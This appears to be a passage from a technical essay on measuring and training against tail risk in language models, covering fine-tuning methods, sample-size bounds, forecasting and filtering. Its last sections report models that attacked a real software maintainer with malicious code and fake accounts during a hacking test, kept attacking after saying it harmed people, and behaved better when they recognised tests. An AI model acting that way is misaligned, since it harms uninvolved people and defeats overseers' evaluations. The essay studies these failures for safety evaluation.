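Liu and colleagues measured ES separately for each held-out prompt. They drew 64 responses per prompt, so their ES at 20% averages the worst 13. Their main experiments used the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M and repeated each training run five times. One task was to reduce harmful responses, as scored by a cost model from the Safe-RLHF project. Another was the movie-review task, for which they defined the loss as 1 minus the classifier's probability that the review is positive. They didn't include ordinary RLHF, so the closest substitute is RA-RLHF trained at α = 90%.

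| Model | Harm score, ES at 20% | Harm score, ES at 80% | Reviews, ES at 20% | Reviews, ES at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia-70M | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| One model for all levels | −8.54 | −9.19 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

At face value, these results are the best published case for tail training. Training on nearly the whole distribution left a much worse tail than training on the worst tenth and, on reviews, a worse tail than no training at all. The single adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each level.

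However, the review figures can't all be right. For the model trained at 90%, the reported average loss is 0.71 over the worst 20% of responses and 0.11 over the worst 80%. The worst 20% make up a quarter of the worst 80%, and this loss is never negative, so the average over the worst 80% must be at least about 0.18.

The harm figures have a different problem, an unusually regular gap between two models. Liu and colleagues repeated that task with a model more than 100 times as large as Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Before the new training, its ES at 20% was 2.70, almost the same as Pythia-70M's 2.83. For all five RA-RLHF models trained at a single α, Llama's figure is exactly 0.11 lower than Pythia's. Separate training runs would rarely produce such a regular difference. The direction of the results is plausible, but someone needs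 to repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the size of the effects.

Both studies also used a broad tail, with training levels of 10% or more. A failure that happens once in 1,000 responses makes up only 0.5% of the worst 20%, so it hardly affects an ES at that level. A smaller α would give rare failures more weight but leave very few responses to average. Even at 12.5%, the ES of 100 responses depends on only about a dozen of them.

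### Looking for failures that have become rare

Training has the same shortage of bad responses. At α = 1%, a batch of 128 contains one or two responses from the worst 1%, and the method discards the rest, wasting the compute used to generate them. If a failure happens once in 10,000 responses, a full run of 194 batches would produce it only two or three times. As training makes a failure rarer, the model gets fewer chances to unlearn it.

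The method of Zhao and colleagues, called RePULSe, trains a second model to produce the failures. The second model aims at responses in proportion to

π(y | x) × exp(b L(x, y)),

where b controls how strongly it prefers high losses. It therefore concentrates on bad responses that the first model is still fairly likely to give. Since the second model matches this target only roughly, the method reweights its samples to correct for the mismatch. The first model then gets two kinds of update at once: ordinary reinforcement learning on its own responses, and a direct reduction in the probability of the bad ones.

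They first tested RePULSe on a problem small enough to solve exactly. DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, had to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), and they calculated the total probability of completions containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Ordinary training lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it to a far smaller value, with nearly the same average reward. This evidence is unusually clean because the result has no sampling error and the word list is separate from the toxicity classifier that supplied the reward, but it covers only one prompt and completions of at most two tokens.

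The larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which wrote up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. Here a response counted as a failure if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. Zhao and colleagues checked 50,000 responses from each trained version of the smaller model and 10,000 from each version of the larger one. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and failure rate, though for the smaller model this was true only where failures were already rare. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. They report similar conclusions for the average reward of the worst responses.

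The researchers also attacked the models by searching for a string of ten tokens that would cause a failure when added to a prompt. RePULSe seemed to make these attacks succeed less often, but each test used only ten prompts.

RePULSe's advantage depends on ordinary training having little left to gain. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for drift, so the models kept improving for longer, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe. They expect RePULSe to outperform them eventually in that setting too, but lacked the computing power to check.

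### Risk at each token and against an opponent

All the methods above use static risk, which is computed from the tail of the loss over whole responses. Nested risk instead applies a risk measure at every token, working backwards from the last, and can give a very different value.

Suppose α is 10% and a response takes a risky turn 10% of the time. The loss is 10 in 10% of the responses that take that turn, and 0 in all other responses. A loss of 10 therefore occurs 1% of the time, so the static ES is 1. The nested calculation first finds the ES of what follows each turn, which is 10 after the risky turn and 0 otherwise, and then takes the ES of those two values, which is 10. With hundreds of tokens, extremely unlikely sequences can dominate the nested result.

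Nested risk can also be lower than static risk. In the earlier chatbot example, steady and erratic prompts each have an ES of 5, and an equal mix of the two has an ES of 6.25. If the first step determines the kind of prompt, the nested ES of the mix is only 5. A developer therefore can't assume that nested ES is more cautious than static ES. Nested ES is easier to optimize, though, because the value at each token depends only on what can still follow, so an algorithm can plan one step at a time without tracking past losses.

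Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add nested risk to DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. They compare the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to each possible next token, apply a risk measure to the differences, and add up the results over the response. The training objective combines this sum with the usual DPO loss. They report a better balance between performance and drift from the original model on movie reviews, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and the AlpacaEval benchmark.

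This method controls the risk of drift from the original model. Limiting drift can preserve useful abilities, but if the original model answers a question dangerously, a model that never drifts will give the same dangerous answer. Controlling drift well is therefore not evidence that the method reduces the tail risk of harm.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, address a different source of risk, which is how the opponent happens to respond. Their method builds on training that treats two copies of a model as opponents and rewards each response by the probability that annotators would prefer it to the opponent's. Ordinary versions maximize the average of this probability. Suppose one response wins with probability 60% against everything the opponent might write, while another wins with probability 65% against nine tenths of the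 opponent's responses and 15% against the rest. Both average 60%, but a player who considers only the worst tenth of cases prefers the first.

Horwitz and colleagues report that risk-averse training improved win rates on safety, including on categories of harm held out from training, with no statistically significant drop in general preference win rates. This is encouraging for reliability across different kinds of prompt. But a bad outcome in this game may mean only that the opponent wrote something unusually good, and win probabilities are bounded between 0 and 1, so they hardly reflect how severe a failure is. The main analysis applies risk to the opponent, but the framework can also apply it to prompts, the model's own responses, and groups of annotators or harms, which are closer to what a safety evaluator wants.

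### Whether a better score means less harm

People who favor tail training can argue that a learned score doesn't have to be perfect. If it mostly tracks harm, a large improvement in the tail of the score should bring some improvement in the tail of actual harm. Liu and colleagues also checked their results with a different scorer, asking Gemma 4, a Google language model with 31 billion parameters, to rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On the harm task, it almost never rated the original model safer than the adjustable one.

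That check supports the claim that training reduced harm overall, but it is weak evidence for tail training in particular. Gemma compared the adjustable model only with untrained models and other tail-averse ones, not with a model trained for a good average. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing responses were.

The main reason for doubt is that selecting the worst-scoring responses also selects the scorer's errors. The score can be written as S = L + ε, where L is the true loss and the error ε averages zero over all responses. A response can score in the worst 1% because its loss is high or because its error is. If L and ε are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the worst 1% of responses by score have an average score of about 2.98 and an average true loss of about 2.38. The error in this group therefore averages about 0.60 instead of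 zero. If the error has a heavier tail than the loss, its share of the score grows as the selected fraction α shrinks.

An example with yes-or-no labels shows how a reward model's errors affect training. Suppose that 1% of responses are harmful, with a loss of 10, and the rest have a loss of 0. The reward model flags 80% of the harmful responses and 2% of the harmless ones, so it classifies about 98% of all responses correctly, but 71% of those it flags are harmless. If training removes everything flagged, ES at 1% falls to 0 when measured with the reward model. The true ES falls from 10 to about 2, a smaller improvement than the measured one. The reward model misses all the remaining harmful responses, so more training with it can't remove them and testing with it can't detect them.

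The published examples contain errors of this sort. One of Chaudhary and colleagues' prompts called a film awful and its plot stupid, then stopped after the words "The acting". RA-RLHF continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which the classifier gave a loss of −0.69, compared with 1.50 for ordinary RLHF's continuation. The lower loss is a better score, but the review now contradicts itself, and a negative review would not have harmed anyone. Zhao and colleagues found that nonsense and irrelevant text also typically get low rewards. After reading samples, they set their failure threshold low enough that most responses below it were clearly bad, accepting that it would miss other bad responses.

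A method that searches for low rewards may also find more of the reward model's mistakes, because its second model learns to find whatever scores worst. People can catch acceptable responses that were scored too low by reading samples from the apparent tail, but they would also need to read responses from outside it to catch harmful ones that score well.

### An experiment that could settle the question

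Liu and colleagues suggest that people score a set of responses to each prompt and researchers average the worst scores. This would replace the learned score with numerical grades from an independent source, which the current evidence lacks.

For a convincing comparison, researchers would train copies of the same model with ordinary RLHF and with a tail-averse method, using the same reward model and the same number of samples. They would compare versions that had drifted equally far from the original model. They would repeat each training run several times, then generate fresh responses to prompts that neither method had used. Graders who didn't know which model wrote a response would rate its harm on a scale fine enough at the severe end to distinguish a bad failure from a catastrophic one.

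Choosing which responses to grade is the difficult part. Grading only those that the reward model scores worst would miss the failures it doesn't detect, while grading a purely random sample would mean grading mostly harmless text. Graders could avoid both problems by rating a mixture, such as the 2,000 worst-scoring of 100,000 responses from each model and a random 2,000 of the other 98,000. Each response in the random group would count 49 times, so a single severe failure there would represent about 49 that the reward model had missed. This would make the estimate very noisy, so the random group would have to be large enough to distinguish the two methods.

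If tail-averse training lowered ES by about as much on the independent grades as on the training score, the learned score would have been good enough for that model and that kind of harm. If ES fell only on the training score, better reward models would matter more than better tail objectives. The researchers should also grade helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request would also have a low ES.

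## How many evaluation samples a tail claim needs

Severe failures are rare, so experiments that grade a random sample of responses need a large sample, as do tests of safety claims. One view is that this shortage of data limits verification far more than problems with elicitability do. Yes-or-no harm labels are a good way to examine this view because they allow ES to be scored on its own, so any remaining difficulty comes from the data.

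### What a clean test proves

Let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose n independent tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

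With these labels ES is p/α, up to a maximum of 1, so after 1,000 clean tests ES at α = 1% could still be as high as 0.30. To show that ES is below some limit e, an evaluator needs about 3/(αe) clean tests:

| Claim | α = 10% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES below 0.1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| ES below 0.01 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

A system can easily fail such a test even though the claim is true. Certifying ES below 0.01 at α = 1% means showing that the system fails on fewer than one response in 10,000. A system that fails once in 30,000 responses has a third of that failure rate, but it gets through 30,000 tests without a failure only 37% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 tests. A system that fails once in 100,000 responses passes this plan 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the plan that allows none. The evaluator has to choose the plan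 before testing starts or use a sequential test.

The rule also works for graded losses with a known maximum B. Let v be the worst loss seen in n tests. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of all outcomes are worse than v, and each of these has a loss of at most B. Since ES is never above v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/α,

ES ≤ v + (B − v) × 3/(nα).

For example, if grades run from 0 to 1 and the worst of 1,000 grades is 0.25, ES at 1% could be as high as 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.48, with most of that figure coming from outcomes that are not in the sample.

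These numbers assume that each test draws a new prompt. Suppose an evaluator instead runs 300 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures in 30,000 responses. If 1% of the prompts in the pool always cause a failure, there is a 5% chance that the 300 include none of them, and repeating the 300 doesn't change that. The bound on the failure rate is therefore 1%, the same as for 300 tests, and ES at α = 1% could be as high as 1.

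### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Repeating a query is useful for a different purpose, estimating how often that particular query leads to harm. Angell and colleagues tested five models already trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 plainly harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. They first generated one response per query with random sampling switched off, then up to 10,000 per query with it on.

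| Model | Queries with a harmful response, one response each | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per query, it had given them to more.

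The last column counts queries for which harm is possible and not extremely rare, but it is easy to misread as a failure rate. A query that leads to harm once in 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of being counted, although its ES at α = 1% is only 0.01. A query with no harmful response in 10,000 samples still isn't proven safe, since by the rule of three its failure rate could be 0.03% and its ES at α = 1% 0.03.

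Such counts also support Angell and colleagues' finding that innocent rewordings can greatly change the risk. For 100 of the queries, they drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings. The share of these queries with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

### Reweighting samples from an altered model

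Measuring a rate to within about 10% takes around 100 observed failures. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses, that means a million samples. Importance sampling, an old method for studying rare events, can reduce this number. The evaluator draws responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful text much more often, then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, q(x) is the probability that the altered one does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from k samples is

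(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives those same responses half the time. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures. The method also works for graded losses if the evaluator replaces h(x) with max(L(x) − v, 0) and uses the result to compute ES.

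Angell and colleagues found that this method matched brute-force estimates from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. They also tested it on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Its advantage over plain sampling was largest where these faults were rarest.

Their comparison leaves out queries for which brute force found no harm, which is where a faster method would be most useful. For one such query, the method estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling. Even the brute-force figures are noisy, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 measured with 10,000 samples has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

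The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can, but it can still be badly wrong in a typical run. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second only once in a million. A set of 500 samples almost never includes the second kind, so the estimate is usually about 0.0001, half the true rate, and nothing in the samples indicates a problem. When the second kind does appear, its weight is 100 and the estimate jumps to about 0.2, 1,000 times too high.

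Long responses make extreme weights more likely. A response's weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios at each token, so a 5% difference in the same direction at each of 200 tokens produces a weight of about 17,000. For this reason, Angell and colleagues kept the altered model close to the original and chose among candidate versions by how closely each approximated the ideal sampler. Their method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often lack.

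A clean result from an altered model doesn't automatically support a safety claim about the original either, because the rule of three bounds only the altered model's failure rate. One remedy is to draw half the responses from the original model. The mixture produces any given kind of harm at least half as often as the original does, so n clean samples bound the original's failure rate at 6/n. This bound holds even if the altered model is a poor choice, but it requires twice as many samples as testing the original alone.

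Eshra and colleagues search for rare prompts instead of rare responses, and need no access to the model's internals. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps the share that produced the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps 10% at each of two steps and 20% of the final group passes the target threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. They reached severe cases with as few as 200 model responses. Those cases were very long or repetitive outputs, which are easy to measure exactly and vary by degree. A failure that gives no partial signs beforehand would be much harder to find this way.

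### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They assume that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly, as aψ + b with a < 0. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this. Under general conditions the tail approaches one of three shapes, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel shape.

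They fit the line to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is where the line equals log(1/n):

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the matching probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). In practice, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −log p has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues in the same way:

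| One query in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a failure probability above | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.017 |
| Source | measured | measured | forecast | forecast |

These figures are values at risk, with failure probability as the loss and α = 1/n. The expected shortfall is higher. If the line continues to the end of the tail, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries have an average failure probability of about 0.008, roughly four times the value at risk.

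Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

| Forecast | Extreme-value method, typical error | Bell curve, typical error |
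|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The typical error was still a factor of 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

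To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed one half. In tests of which system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions, the forecasts were off by only 0.05 on average.

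This is good evidence for extrapolating across two or three orders of magnitude when the queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test beyond that range, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment spans six orders of magnitude. They also give no margin of error for a line fitted to ten points. In the example above, if the second measurement were one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.017 to 0.006. The data also can't confirm that the line continues, for much the same reason that no scoring rule can confirm a tail index.

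Angell and colleagues (2026) followed up with a forecast that doesn't need the straight line. They estimated failure probabilities for 7,725 rewordings of harmful queries by importance sampling, and used 30% of them to predict the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is 63%. The predictions closely matched the held-out queries at several thresholds. However, the formula gives zero for any τ above the worst evaluation query, so it can't predict a risk greater than those already found. The held-out queries also weren't very new, because each original had 25 rewordings and a random split almost always puts some of them in both the evaluation and held-out sets.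 The result shows that evaluators can predict the risk of new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

### Filtering responses with human ratings

Developers can also add a filter to the model and make the claim about the filtered system. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to set the filter's threshold so that ES stays below a chosen target. The method is "conformal", meaning that it uses rated examples to calibrate the system without assumptions about how the model works.

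1. Draw n prompts at random and generate several responses to each.
2. Have people rate how harmful every response is, and have an automated scorer rate them too.
3. For each possible threshold λ, keep the responses that the automated scorer puts below λ. Record the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt, or 0 if none is left.
4. Estimate the ES of these worst ratings and add a margin for chance.
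5. Choose the loosest threshold for which the total stays within the target, provided that all stricter thresholds do too.

In deployment, the system generates responses until one scores below λ, or declines to answer. The estimate plus margin in step 4, for 95% confidence, is

estimated ES + 1.645 × s/(α√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the worst ratings after raising any below the estimated VaR to that level.

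With about 95% confidence, the filtered system's ES on human ratings will be within the target. This guarantee holds even if the automated scorer is poor. A poor scorer only makes the filter stricter, so the system has to generate more responses or refuse more often. Tail-averse fine-tuning has no such protection against errors in the reward model.

The experiment used Detoxify, an automated toxicity classifier, in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data as the automated scorers. Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts, generated 40 responses to each, kept at most 32 after removing poor or repetitive ones, and used 60% of the prompts for calibration. Calibrating with human raters at this scale could take up to 192,000 ratings. The method stayed within its targets for tails of 50%, 25% and 10%.

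A tail of 10% contains 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts, enough for the margin formula to work well. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so it works badly for rare failures. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a worst rating of 1 at some threshold and the rest are close to 0, so ES at α = 1% is about 0.1. A set of 1,000 rated prompts contains no such failure 37% of the time. Both the estimate and the margin are then close to 0, and the method accepts the threshold even for a target of 0.05. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 1,000 prompts is still consistent with an ES as high as 0.30.

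Chen and colleagues also describe two versions whose confidence bounds are valid for any sample size. One treats a fixed share of the outcomes as if they had the worst possible rating. With 6,000 prompts, that share is about 1.8%, which exceeds α = 1%, so the bound is the maximum rating. This version requires more than 18,000 prompts to certify anything at that level. The other is tighter in the tail, but in the experiments it was still more conservative than the approximation.

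The method requires a numerical rating for each response, and Chen and colleagues leave comparisons to future work. They point out that each comparison involves two responses, so the analysis would need the theory of U-statistics, which are averages over pairs. They expect that the method can be adapted. But this theory wouldn't provide a scale of severity, so a guarantee about ES would still need one of the assumptions that turn comparisons into losses.

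### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the harm labels are correct. In practice an automated judge usually assigns them, and most of its flags can be false, as with the reward model in the fine-tuning example. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful response and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million responses, it flags 100 harmful and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags are false. The measured ES at α = 1% is then 0.11, eleven times the true value of 0.01.

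With this judge, a perfectly safe system would get about 30 false flags in 30,000 tests and have practically no chance of a clean result. People can remove the false flags by reviewing everything the judge flags, but that doesn't reveal the failures it misses. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), and certifying ES below 0.01 takes about 37,500 tests instead of 30,000. Making that correction requires measuring the share of failures the judge catches, which takes many real failures.

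False flags could also affect the table of repeated samples. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of completely safe queries will get at least one flag in 10,000 responses, about the same as the share reported for Qwen2.5-7B. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge's rate of false flags was lower than this. It flagged nothing for 82% of the queries, so if false flags were equally likely on every query, their rate could be at most about one in 50,000. However, a judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's.

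Real investigations face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew of and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, so reading the other transcripts more carefully would not have found it.

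### When tests differ from deployment

The rule of three applies only to the population that the tests came from. Chen and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only prompts from the same distribution as the rated ones, and Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the kind of query. If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most k times the rate in tests, so n clean tests bound the deployment rate at 3k/n. With k = 10, certifying ES below 0.01 at α = 1% takes 300,000 clean tests. If a kind of prompt appears in deployment but never in the tests, no finite k exists, and the tests provide no evidence about that kind of prompt.

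OpenAI's simulated deployments reduce this mismatch by reusing real conversations, though they can't measure very rare failures. A harder problem arises when a model can tell it is being tested. The best-documented example is an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that models took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

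In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to.

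The newer Claude models look far safer, but they also recognized the purpose of the test much more often. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from models behaving well when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's result could instead overstate its risk. In 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often when it believes real people are involved.

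The form of the test matters too. In replays of the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added information to the models' notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Six of the seven models often continued the attack even in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. A safety test made up of questions would have given all six much better results than their behavior justified.

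A larger test doesn't correct for a model recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails in 1% of the runs it takes to be real, never fails in runs it recognizes as tests, and recognizes 90% of tests. The measured failure rate is 0.1% and the measured ES at α = 1% is 0.1, but in deployment the failure rate is 1% and ES is 1. More tests would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

An evaluator who knew which tests the model had recognized could discard them. If a model passed 1,000 tests but recognized 900 of them, the other 100 would bound the failure rate at 3% instead of 0.3%. But recognition is hard to measure. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, and a model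 can recognize a test without mentioning it.
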